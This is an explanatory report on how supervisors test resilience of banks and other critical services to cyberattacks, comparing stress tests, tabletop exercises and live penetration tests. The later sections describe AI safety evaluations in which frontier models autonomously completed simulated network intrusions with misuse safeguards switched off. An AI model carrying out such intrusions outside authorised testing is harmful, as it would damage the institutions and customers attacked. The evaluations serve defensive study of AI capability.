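# Stress tests and tabletop exercises for AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical sectors

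## Stress tests, tabletop exercises and live attack tests: what each one is

Cyber resilience testing checks, before a serious attack happens, whether the institutions behind an essential service could keep it running or restore it. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee the institutions in a sector, initiate most of these tests and can ask or require institutions to take part. The tests focus on critical sectors (banking and payments, electricity, hospitals and telecoms), whose failure soon harms people well beyond the institutions themselves. In one type of test, specialists fill in a questionnaire. In another, managers talk through an invented crisis, and in a third, hired attackers break into a bank's working systems.

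Advances in AI have made the choice between these methods more pressing. In November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, announced plans to use several of them (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The Bank will include an AI scenario in its 2027 stress test. It is also updating CBEST, its programme of live attack tests, and it scheduled a December exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to simultaneous AI-related incidents. No single method fully tests whether a sector would keep working through AI-enabled attacks, so a supervisor has to decide which part of that question to ask first.

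### Flaws, fixes and the difference between exposure and resilience

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw, and a patch fixes it. In *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Yong (2026) writes that frontier models can find critical vulnerabilities and develop effective exploits on their own, which reduces the expertise, time and money needed for a sophisticated attack. In May 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly judged that these models already outperform a skilled human practitioner and are faster and cheaper.

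Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, but they must then deal with each one they find, while an attacker needs only one that somebody missed. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists the steps that follow the discovery of a flaw: staff must rule out a false alarm, judge how much the flaw matters, work out which systems and services contain it, assign it to a team, fix it, test the fix and install it safely.

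All of this concerns exposure: how much an attacker could reach and exploit. Resilience, in the sense that matters most for a stress test, is how well an institution keeps a service going once an attack has succeeded, and how fast it restores whatever has stopped. The two can come apart. A hospital with old, badly patched software has high exposure, but it may still treat patients through an attack if its wards can work from paper and the staff have practised doing so. A bank with excellent defences may never have tried to rebuild its records from a backup. (The Bank of England uses "operational resilience" more widely, to include preventing disruption in the first place.)

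Frontier AI affects exposure most directly, but it can also weaken resilience, because engineers who rush to install a patch can cause an outage. The Bank expects that the financial sector will have to patch far faster and more often even if defenders stay ahead of attackers, and that it will make more errors as a result.

### From bank capital to stopped services

Stress tests became well known after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banking regulators wanted to know whether banks' assets could withstand another shock. They tested capital, roughly the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. In a capital stress test, the supervisor describes a severe recession, the bank or the supervisor estimates the losses, and the supervisor compares the remaining capital with a required minimum. For example, a bank that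 starts with £10 billion of capital and loses £4 billion has £6 billion left, which is enough if its minimum is £5 billion. These tests continue, and the Bank of England's December *Financial Stability Report* (2025) contains that year's results.

Capital is little help when the service itself has stopped. If an attacker has scrambled the records of who paid whom, the £6 billion can pay for engineers now and compensate customers later, but it cannot reconstruct the records or let a shop take payments that afternoon. The bank needs clean data, working machines, people who know how to rebuild them, and time. A cyber stress test therefore uses a hypothetical scenario, as the capital test does, but measures mainly in hours and days. Instead of minimum capital, it can use an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to a service that a firm or supervisor regards as acceptable.

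Financial effects still matter in cyber stress tests. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has pointed out that operational incidents can threaten financial stability beyond their immediate effect on users. In its 2024 cyber stress test, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked banks to estimate their losses as well as show how they would recover.

### What makes something a cyber stress test

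The most explicit definition comes from the EU's cybersecurity agency, in ENISA's *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025). A cyber stress test is "a targeted assessment of the resilience of individual entities", covering their ability to withstand significant cyber incidents and recover from them, with critical services still available, in different risk scenarios. "Targeted" means that the authority picks a few specific threats and leaves the rest of an institution's security alone. ENISA names six characteristics:

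- **Resilience focus.** The aim is to find the points at which an institution would fail. The scenario is not a forecast.
- **Scenarios.** Everything hangs on a "what if" that stays plausible and close to real conditions.
- **Stress levels.** The scenario gets worse in steps. A Belgian test of energy companies in 2024 began with a low threat, such as an attack with small firearms. It moved up to sabotage combined with shortages of spare parts, and ended with coordinated physical and cyber attacks amid widespread unrest.
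- **Resilience metrics.** Typical ones are the time to detect an attack and the time to recover from it.
- **Individual and independent work.** Each institution answers by itself, to its own timetable, usually through a detailed questionnaire.
- **A systemic view.** The authority starts from the risks to the whole sector and looks across the answers for dependencies, for instance too many companies relying on one supplier.

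The last two are hard to combine. An institution working alone can describe its own plan, but it has to guess what everyone else will do, and the supervisor then has to infer how dozens of separate plans would interact. The Bank of England departed from this part of the definition in its 2024 test by also holding workshops where participants discussed their responses, according to its page on the *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, as the programme is now called.

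ENISA also regards stress tests as more objective than audits because they use metrics. That seems too generous, since a recovery time reported by a bank is still the bank's own estimate. The ECB addressed this in its 2024 test by adding a practical check. All 109 banks had to respond to a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attacker had compromised the bank's main core system. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out an actual IT recovery and supply evidence that it had worked, and supervisors visited those banks on site. Stress tests are therefore usually, but not always, desk-based.

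### The neighbouring methods

**Audit.** An auditor compares an institution's security measures with a standard or a set of legal requirements, before or after an incident. Cybersecurity audits have mostly been used for compliance, and ENISA describes them as broad, costly and lengthy.

In a **tabletop exercise**, decision-makers talk through an unfolding scenario without touching live systems. According to *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a tabletop lasts two to eight hours and is usually for middle managers and above. ENISA's stress-test handbook distinguishes exercises, in which participants share information and collaborate, from stress tests, in which each institution answers alone. This distinction is less clear when a single company holds a tabletop for its own board.

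In a **full simulation**, the teams that would handle a real incident carry out their actual procedures in a simulated environment over a day or more. Zacharis and colleagues call this an operational exercise. It can cover a whole sector, as in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), which tested how UK finance would respond to an infrastructure failure serious enough to require a total shutdown.

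In a **threat-led penetration test**, intelligence specialists identify who would plausibly attack a particular institution, and testers then try to break into its systems by imitating those attackers, who may be a hostile state, a criminal group or an insider. The UK's version, CBEST, takes place on the live production systems of the most important financial institutions. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that an accredited company carries out the attack within legal and ethical limits. The ECB published a European counterpart, TIBER-EU, in 2018. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the UK's live attacks with an American focus on tabletop exercises.

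The costs differ too, and for exercises there is a rough way to estimate one part of them. Zacharis and colleagues offer a formula for the preparation time in months:

preparation time = 6 + (days × complexity × stakeholder groups) ÷ team experience

The last three quantities are scores from 1 to 5. The guide's example is a two-day national operational exercise that scores 5 for complexity, 5 for stakeholders and 3 for the planning team's experience, which gives 6 + (2 × 5 × 5) ÷ 3, or about 23 months. A half-day tabletop with a complexity of 2, three stakeholder groups and the same team would need 6 + (0.5 × 2 × 3) ÷ 3, or seven months. Elsewhere, the guide gives only four to eight weeks for planning a tabletop, which is hard to reconcile with the formula's six-month minimum. The formula is therefore more reliable for ranking exercises by planning time than for estimating how many months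 each one needs.

### One corrupted database, examined five ways

The differences are easiest to see with a single event, such as the one in the Bank of England's first full cyber stress test, in 2022. In that scenario, as Financial Institutions News (2023) describes it, an attacker helped by a malicious insider changes payee details at two firms at the same time to redirect payments. Suppose this happens on a Friday afternoon. No systems crash, and payments leave on time but go to the wrong accounts. The weekend's backups copy the false details along with the true ones. By Monday, customers of both firms have complained, and neither firm knows which of its records to trust.

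An auditor could usefully have checked the previous spring whether one employee could change payee details without a colleague's approval, and whether the firm had a backup policy. But a daily backup policy is no evidence that anyone can find the last clean copy, and in this case the most recent copies are bad.

Penetration testers would try to reach the database. If they succeeded, the firm would learn the exact route they took and whether its security staff noticed them on the way. No desk-based method can produce such good evidence about exposure. The testers would then stop, because nobody would authorise them to falsify real customers' payments. The firm would still not know whether it could detect the false entries and undo them. The second firm's position would also remain unknown, unless it was being tested too.

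A stress test starts roughly where the testers stop. The supervisor tells both firms to assume that the data is already corrupt, then asks how long they would take to recognise the problem as corruption and not an ordinary fault, how old their last reliable copy is, and how else they could send urgent payments in the meantime. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* lists the speed of that first diagnosis among the things the Bank wanted to learn. The Bank ran the test as a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass or fail. One finding was that each firm needs to consider how its own containment measures would affect others. The weakness of a stress test is that the answers are estimates, so a firm can write "restored within 24 hours" in good faith and be wrong by a week.

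In a tabletop exercise on the same event, executives would have to decide whether to stop all payments on Monday morning, which harms every customer, or carry on and send more money to the attacker. The questionnaire can cover that decision only in the abstract. An afternoon's exercise might reveal that the head of operations and the chief executive each believe the decision is theirs. It gives no reliable evidence about the restoration, because an engineer can say the database is back without having to restore it.

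A full simulation would bring both firms, the operator of the payment system and the authorities into the same exercise. One firm might disconnect from the payment system to protect itself, leaving the other waiting for money it was counting on. Neither firm would have seen this working alone. A full simulation takes a long time to prepare and covers only one scenario, and the damage is still simulated.

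| Method | Who takes part | Contact with live systems | What it measures | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Auditors and the institution's staff | Inspection at most | Security measures against a standard | High, because of its breadth | Whether the measures work in an attack |
| Cyber stress test | Specialists at each institution, separately | Usually none | Ability to maintain or restore a service, and how fast | Low | Unverified estimates; interaction between institutions |
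| Tabletop exercise | Decision-makers, together | None | Decisions, roles, communication | Low to medium | Whether the technical work would succeed |
| Full simulation | Response teams, often from many institutions | Usually a simulated environment | Procedures and coordination under time pressure | Very high | Anything outside its one storyline |
| Threat-led penetration test | Hired testers against the institution's defenders | Yes | Prevention, detection, response | High | Recovery from real damage; other institutions |

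The last column matters most for a supervisor worried about AI. In July 2026 the Bank of England wrote that its testing would probably need to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once, on failures that spread through shared technology suppliers, and on whether existing arrangements are still enough when there is less time to contain an incident. A penetration test of one bank shows little about the first two. Ten banks could each do well in CBEST and still all stop operating at once if they depend on the same compromised program.

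This is a reason to use stress tests and simulations as the main instruments for the sector-wide question, and live attacks to check the assumptions about how far an intruder would get. ENISA suggests combining methods, for example by following a stress test with an exercise. The Bank is already pairing the two for a different threat. Its 2026 stress test covers disruption at a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power over the internet), and the Bank has aligned the scenario with that year's market-wide simulation.

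## How supervisors measure resilience to a cyberattack

The most important impact tolerance in the UK's cyber stress tests is the one for payments. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, set it in March 2021. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) explains that the system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of their value date, the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible scenario.

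The FPC's tolerance is a deadline, so the time it allows for recovery depends on when the disruption starts. If a payment system that closes at 6 p.m. fails at 9 a.m., engineers have nine hours to restore it and work through that day's payments, but they have only two hours if it fails at 4 p.m.

In March 2023 the FPC added two exceptions. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) attributes them to what the FPC learned from that test. The first covers cases where meeting the deadline would do more harm than missing it. For example, a bank with corrupted payee records could send every payment by 6 p.m. but send many of them to criminals. The second covers cases where a firm cannot restore its service until another organisation, such as the operator of the payment system, has recovered. Firms still have to prepare for both situations. They should plan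 and test their response, and invest enough to limit the effect on financial stability until the service returns.

The exceptions make the tolerance more sensible but harder to apply. Supervisors could once simply check whether a firm had met the deadline. Now, if a firm misses it, they have to judge whether the delay was justified and whether the firm did enough to protect others in the meantime. Regulated firms also set impact tolerances for their own important services, so a firm may have to meet more than one limit.

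### Why two ten-hour outages can do different harm

Time to recover, the most familiar measure of resilience, runs from the start of the disruption until the service works normally again. People may disagree about when that is. An engineer might consider the service restored when the machines restart, but a customer might not until the late payment arrives.

Three other measures fill in what it leaves out. Time to detect runs from the attacker's first damaging action until the institution recognises it. The share of service maintained is the proportion of normal work that the institution still completes during the disruption, perhaps by hand or through another payment system. The backlog is the work that fell due during the disruption and remains undone. For a steady flow of payments, the arithmetic is simple:

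backlog = normal hourly volume × (1 − share maintained) × hours of disruption

time to clear it = backlog ÷ (hourly capacity after recovery − normal hourly volume)

Two hypothetical firms each receive 10,000 payments an hour, day and night, and must process each payment by midnight on the day it arrives. Both lose their main system at 4 a.m. and restore it at 2 p.m. Each can then process 12,000 payments an hour, which leaves 2,000 an hour for catching up. Firm A has a tested manual process that handles 80% of its normal volume, while Firm B has none.

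| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Share of service maintained | 80% | 0% |
| Backlog at 2 p.m. | 20,000 payments | 100,000 payments |
| Time to clear the backlog | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Payments unfinished at midnight | 0 | 80,000 |

Firm A clears its backlog exactly at midnight and meets the tolerance. Firm B leaves a third of the day's payments unfinished. If it works through them in order of arrival, it delays the next day's payments too, and 32,000 of those are late at the following midnight, 34 hours after the firm counted as recovered. A supervisor who collected only recovery times would rate the two firms as equally resilient.

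Even this example treats all payments alike. A late payment on a house purchase can leave a family with nowhere to sleep, which is far more serious than a late payment for a streaming subscription. The share of service maintained is therefore more useful if the firm also reports which payments it could still make.

### Three ways for a stopped service to threaten the financial system

The FPC's concern goes beyond the customers of one firm. The Bank of England describes three ways an operational incident could spread: operational contagion, financial contagion and a loss of confidence.

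Operational contagion occurs when an outage at one institution disrupts the work of others. In January 2024, criminals attacked EquiLend, a securities trading platform, with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. EquiLend's trading services went down, and its clients had difficulty managing their own risks and filing regulatory reports.

Financial contagion begins when an outage leaves someone short of money. Banks normally use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so a bank that cannot send payments may leave healthy banks without cash they expected. The Bank cites Kotidis and Schreft (2022), who used confidential data on an attack against an American technology provider. The attack made it harder for several banks to send payments through Fedwire, a payment system run by the US central bank. Other banks therefore received less and had to draw on their reserves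 or borrow to stop the shortage from spreading.

The Bank considers a loss of confidence the most likely route from an operational disruption to financial instability. Staff can process payments manually and a bank can borrow cash, but trust is harder to replace. If customers suspect that their bank has the same weakness as one that was attacked, they may withdraw their money even though their own bank was not. The routes can also reinforce one another. If an outage at one firm leaves several banks short of cash, people may doubt how well banks in general manage their cash.

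*Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) lists signs that firms could watch for in each channel. Financial signs include higher funding costs and a widening gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. An operational sign is the failure of infrastructure that nobody can quickly replace. Signs of weakening confidence include firms hoarding cash, demanding more collateral or withdrawing from a market. Supervisors can use these signs to ask not only about repair times but also, for example, how long a bank would keep trading with a partner whose trades were not completing.

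### The 2022 test: false payee details

The 2022 test, which used falsified payee details, covered retail payments, the everyday payments of households and businesses. Both systemic and smaller firms took part. The Bank wanted to explore how quickly firms could diagnose the problem, and what would happen to financial stability if they missed the tolerance because their data was unreliable.

The test only partly addressed speed, because it could show how a firm would interpret an alarm and respond to it, but not how long the false details might have gone unnoticed beforehand. Firms in the scenario detected and confirmed the attack outside business hours, and the Bank did not examine the controls that would have detected it. With corrupted data, the time before detection may matter most, since each hour can add more misdirected payments.

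The main lessons concerned what firms could do while the normal service was unavailable. Breeden and Mackinnon thought sending payments through an alternative system could help, provided firms had tested the switch on a large scale and the alternative had enough capacity. Where payments still failed, banks could hand out emergency cash or extend overdrafts. An overdraft lets someone buy food that evening but doesn't shorten the outage, so measures of recovery time would not capture its benefit.

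To restart, a firm would need clean data and a way to reconcile its records, which means comparing two versions and resolving the differences. Breeden and Mackinnon expected payment system operators to be an important source of clean data and urged firms to build tools in advance to automate the comparison. They also asked the industry to settle who could make decisions if the usual committees could not meet quickly enough, especially at night or at the weekend.

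Their letter gives no recovery times and no count of the firms that would have met the deadline. It is useful as a list of things to fix, but an outsider cannot use it to judge how close the sector came to meeting the FPC's tolerance, or to check later whether the sector has improved.

### The 2024 test: trades that do not settle

In 2024 the Bank turned to wholesale finance, meaning dealings between financial institutions. It tested settlement, the stage after a trade when the buyer receives the security and the seller receives the money. Oakes describes a scenario that disrupted firms' connection to the system that settles trades in UK government debt. The participants included universal and specialist banks, along with insurers and building societies that worked through the scenario as customers of the disrupted services.

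The scenario had three variants: a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed cyberattack and a longer attack. In each, nobody could be sure that the settlement data was correct. The variants matter because people's behaviour may change even if the technical fault does not. Other firms are more likely to cut their links once an attack is confirmed, and a bank willing to lend to a customer for a day may be less willing after a week.

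Mackinnon and Benjamin found that participants had mature capabilities for scenario modelling and recovery. Most had a much weaker understanding of the FPC's tolerance and of how their own disruption could cause wider instability. Some had never tested all the workarounds available to them.

Some firms chose to process nothing during the disruption, in some cases because they feared that transactions completed by hand would be difficult to match with the main records afterwards, which would delay the return to normal. This worry is reasonable, and it means that the measures can conflict, because a firm may be able to shorten its recovery by letting the share of service it maintains fall to zero. That may be the better choice for the firm but much worse for the financial system if other institutions depended on the few transactions that staff could have completed by hand.

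Other participants believed that the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some payments ahead of others. The FCA disagreed. It thought that firms should consider giving priority to payments that would limit the damage when a failure to protect markets or financial stability could significantly affect customers. It also thought that rigidly processing payments in the order they were submitted was more likely to break the rules. To give priority to important payments, a firm must be able to identify them during a crisis, and Mackinnon and Benjamin suggested that firms check whether they have the necessary data.

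When a trade fails to settle, the customer lacks cash it was expecting and may have to sell other assets quickly, pushing down their prices. The banks that provided settlement services could offer credit, but the test also showed that they did not know enough about their customers' finances to confirm that they could meet the demand in a longer incident. The workshops and the presence of customers were valuable because a questionnaire sent only to the banks might well have established just that credit was available.

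### Cutting a connection, and the wait to restore it

The finding with the most direct bearing on recovery times concerned disconnection. Banks connect to shared financial infrastructure, such as payment and settlement systems, often through several separate links. In an attack, those links are both a route for infection and the only way to do business. The difficulty builds up in stages:

1. A firm discovers a malicious attack. That firm, and the others with links to it, must decide whether to stay connected.
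2. They disconnect, which can protect the rest of the sector from the attack.
3. Transactions can no longer pass between them. Some workarounds stop too, because staff who process payments by hand may still need the link to send them.
4. The backlog grows, and customers go without money or securities that they were expecting.
5. The firm repairs its systems, but others want assurance from a third party that reconnecting is safe.
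6. Only after that assurance do normal transactions resume.

Participants acknowledged that the fifth stage might take longer than both their own impact tolerances and the FPC's. Suppose a firm disconnects at 9 a.m. and completes its repairs by 1 p.m., with a 6 p.m. deadline for payments. It could truthfully report a repair time of four hours on a stress-test form, with five hours to spare. If outside specialists then need two days to check the repair, its customers wait more than two days. A useful test therefore has to measure the time to repair the systems separately from the time to convince everyone else that the repair worked.

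A firm can disconnect partially by blocking data in one direction, pausing certain data or keeping a reduced connection for manual processing. Mackinnon and Benjamin encouraged firms to explore reduced connections, which might preserve a workaround while lowering the risk of spreading the attack. They also wanted technology and business staff to discuss the choice together beforehand. Engineers may not know which markets would stop if they cut a connection, while traders who want to keep it may not know what could come through it.

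The industry had developed a framework for reconnection by the time of the Bank of England's 2023 letter, but in 2025 it was still working to define best practice. AI-enabled attacks could make banks wait longer to reconnect. In the worst of the Bank's three scenarios for frontier AI, suppliers may be unable to support all their affected clients at once. The specialists who certify that a system is clean could also be overloaded, and then even a bank that had repaired its systems quickly would have to wait for certification.

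### The European Central Bank's test of 109 banks

The ECB's 2024 test, like the Bank of England's, assumed that prevention had failed. All the banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents explaining how they would activate their emergency procedures, keep serving customers and return to normal. Twenty-eight of them, which the ECB chose to cover different countries and business models, also carried out a real recovery.

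The ECB's conclusions, published in July 2024, were that banks had frameworks for response and recovery but could improve them. It wanted banks to be able to meet their own recovery objectives, prepare for a wide enough range of scenarios, and properly assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers. It also wanted better estimates of the direct and indirect losses from an attack. Supervisors gave each bank feedback and used the results in their annual review of its risks.

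The practical recovery is the main improvement on the UK tests. When a bank actually restores a system, it shows that the backup exists, that staff can find and read it, and that the written procedure works, none of which a questionnaire can establish. The evidence is still limited, because the team can prepare for a planned test and has no attacker in the network trying to stop it. The UK's 2024 test revealed more about the behaviour of customers and connected firms, so a supervisor interested in the whole sector would want both kinds of test.

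### From a cloud failure in 2026 to frontier AI in 2027

The Bank of England began its third test, CORST26, in April 2026, using the same cloud scenario as the SIMEX26 simulation. It plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. Institutions that the Bank does not regulate can join as observers and advisers. This could be especially helpful in the cloud scenario, because a bank can estimate how soon it would restart its own applications, but the supplier is better placed to judge when the cloud would return.

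The Bank also intends its future tests to look beyond payments and settlement. That makes resilience harder to measure, because the FPC wrote its tolerance with payments in mind. In 2024 the committee was still considering whether to set tolerances for other vital services, including lending and insurance. Without a tolerance for insurance, a test can show how long people would wait for a payout, but supervisors have no system-wide standard for judging whether the wait is too long.

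Some of the pressure to test for AI came from Parliament. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in financial services, and called for stress tests designed around AI. The Bank replied that it was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational testing. In its November Financial Stability Report, it confirmed the plan for 2027, which sets a date for that commitment.

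According to Business Quarter, the 2027 test will examine how AI-related operational disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual institutions and the wider sector would respond and restore their services. This description is broad enough to include both an AI-enabled attack and an outage caused by hurried patching or the failure of an AI supplier, which would call for different measurements. For example, time to detect is crucial when an intruder is altering records, but hardly matters when a bad patch has switched off every cash machine.

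In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The test's early timing also suggests some urgency, since Oakes described CORST as running once every two years, which would have put the next one in 2028. The earlier date may mean the Bank has to design much of the AI scenario before it has finished analysing the cloud test.

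The Bank of England has already asked whether the present standard of recovery is good enough for the services that matter most to financial stability, and the 2027 test could help to answer that question. In July, the Bank mentioned two stronger options. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which engineers reconstruct a system from scratch on clean machines, isolated from the infected network. The other is a stand-in facility, which would provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down. The rebuild is mainly for recovering from an attack after which no part of the system can be trusted. The stand-in raises the share of service maintained, so it would help even if the rebuild took days. Firm B in the earlier example recovered as quickly as Firm A but needed something like the stand-in.

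Another Bank of England test, the system-wide exploratory scenario, examines how shocks spread through markets and between different kinds of financial institution. The current round already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Turmoil caused by AI is an option for the next round, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), although the Bank has made no decision. Such a test would measure how investors and lenders react to a shock, but would show little about whether a bank could rebuild its payment records.

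International comparison is difficult, partly because the tabletop exercises that American regulators focus on, according to American Banker, do not measure recovery times. The Bank of England wants authorities to make testing more consistent through the G7 and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Measuring recovery times consistently would first require agreement on when the clock starts and stops.

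### How far to trust the figures

A reported recovery time may be a measurement, a model's output or an engineer's best guess. The published results of the UK and ECB tests rest on a mixture of these, and on some assumptions built into the scenarios.

| What the supervisor wants to know | Evidence from the tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How long an attack would go unnoticed | The 2022 scenario began with an attack that firms had already detected | Assumed |
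| Whether a bank can restore its IT | 28 banks carried out a recovery for the ECB | Demonstrated, under test conditions |
| How long other firms would take to recover | Their own plans and answers | Firm's estimate |
| What share of service workarounds would maintain | UK firms described their options, some of which they had not tested | Firm's estimate |
| How customers and markets would suffer | UK participants worked through the effects using data and workshops | Modelled |
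| How long reconnection would take | Participants recognised that it might exceed the tolerances | Firm's estimate |

Demonstrated recoveries deserve the most weight because, unlike written plans, they rule out some basic failures. But restoring a database in a planned test does not prove that a bank could do so while its suppliers were overwhelmed and its customers were queuing outside.

Firms' own estimates are weaker because few firms have experienced the event they are estimating. They are also hard to compare. In 2022 the Bank allowed participants to adapt the scenario to their own business and technology, as long as it remained equally severe. That made the exercise more realistic for each firm, but if two firms had both reported a recovery time of 12 hours, they might have been recovering from rather different attacks.

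The modelled effects on financial stability are the least certain, and more careful work by the participants would only partly help. When the Bank of England reviewed the subject in March 2024, no operational incident in the UK financial sector had ever caused financial instability. In June 2018, 5.2 million Visa transactions in the UK and elsewhere failed to process correctly, and the financial system stayed stable. There is therefore no British example to show how many late payments, over how many days, would start a crisis. The end of the value date is a reasonable and probably cautious limit, but it is still a judgement, and missing it would not necessarily cause a crisis.

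Frontier AI could make the existing estimates too pessimistic or too optimistic. Yong notes that the models can speed up threat detection and incident response, so a well-equipped bank might recover sooner than its old plans suggest. But a firm may have assumed in its estimate that its software supplier will be available and that other banks will be working normally. A widespread AI-enabled attack would call both assumptions into question. For the 2027 test, the Bank could use the ECB's method and require a sample of firms to demonstrate recovery on real systems. Asking every firm to report its repair time, backlog and wait for reconnection separately would cost much less, and would be enough to distinguish Firm A from Firm B.

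## How AI attack capability enters a scenario

A supervisor could write a demanding scenario for 2027 without mentioning AI. If a bank's payment records are corrupt, its engineers need a clean copy, and they search for one in the same way whether a person or an AI model did the damage. Step by step, the case for leaving AI out is:

1. A cyber stress test measures whether an institution can maintain or restore a service once an attack has succeeded.
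2. The answer depends on the damage, such as which systems have stopped and how old the last good backup is.
3. AI-enabled attacks do the same kinds of damage as other attacks.
4. A scenario that describes the damage therefore gives the institution everything it needs, and mentioning AI adds nothing.

Past tests fit this view. When the ECB told 109 banks in 2024 that an attacker had compromised their main core system, the banks could plan a recovery without knowing which tools the attacker had used. British officials largely agree that the damage will be familiar. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups fundamentally. Its head, Richard Horne, expects far more incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as Martin (2026) reports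 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Two banks with identical damage can recover at very different speeds if one is the only victim and the other is one of forty, so the assumption that only the damage matters is weak. AI could change the number of victims, the warning an institution gets, the chance of another attack during recovery, and the reliability of the defences in its plan.

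### Same damage, different circumstances

A bank that is one of forty victims has to compete with the others for help from outside specialists and suppliers. Competition for suppliers' help is part of the worst of the Bank of England's three scenarios for frontier AI. The NCSC thinks AI is highly likely to increase the speed and scale of attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in late November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with victims in several sectors. An increase over a few months is weaker evidence for simultaneous attacks than many victims in one afternoon would be. But the specialists are already busier. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports a warning from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks that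 security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload.

Warning time covers two intervals: from the disclosure of a flaw to the first attack that uses it, and from a break-in to the damage. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and critical infrastructure, lists a shorter response window among the main consequences of AI-assisted attacks. A hospital with a week to install a patch can test it first, but a hospital with one day has to choose between running the flawed software and installing an untested patch that might break something.

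A scenario in which the attacker strikes once and leaves is less realistic when attacks cost little. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers already accept repeated failure because a few successes can pay for all their attempts. If each attempt against a half-restored bank had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops the first may stop all twenty, so the true figure would be lower. The expectation that attackers will return is inferred from costs, and it would be stronger with a record of how often they return during a recovery.

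Recovery plans assume that some defences still work, for example that backups are out of the attacker's reach and alarms can be trusted. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Those weaknesses would matter in an ordinary attack too, so they do not by themselves justify an AI scenario. AI adds to the problem because attackers can use it to look for such weaknesses at every bank with little effort.

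The reply therefore answers the objection, but it supports only a limited role for AI in the scenario. A supervisor could write "forty banks, six hours' warning, and an attacker who returns on day two" without mentioning AI. The designer needs to cite AI capability to justify those numbers, but participants need to hear about it only if it affects a decision. For example, they might have to decide whether to let an AI system disconnect machines without human approval, or what to do if the supplier of their defensive AI has failed.

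### What the cyber ranges measured

Some of the clearest evidence on AI attack capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gives a model a goal and access to a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, then measures how far the model gets without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, became the first model to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish another range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in that range's ordinary IT. Power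 companies can therefore infer little from the failure about how well the model would attack the equipment itself.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The NCSC responded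 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest patches, and the models had only one narrow goal.

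Other conditions may have held the models back. No person guided them, and AISI thought that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old programs. A real bank's network is much larger to search but probably has more forgotten machines to exploit, so it is hard to say which network would be easier to attack.

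The absence of active defenders is probably the most important limitation for a stress test of banks, because large banks employ people to watch for intruders. The disabled safeguards matter less, because a criminal can download a model with weaker protections or remove its protections.

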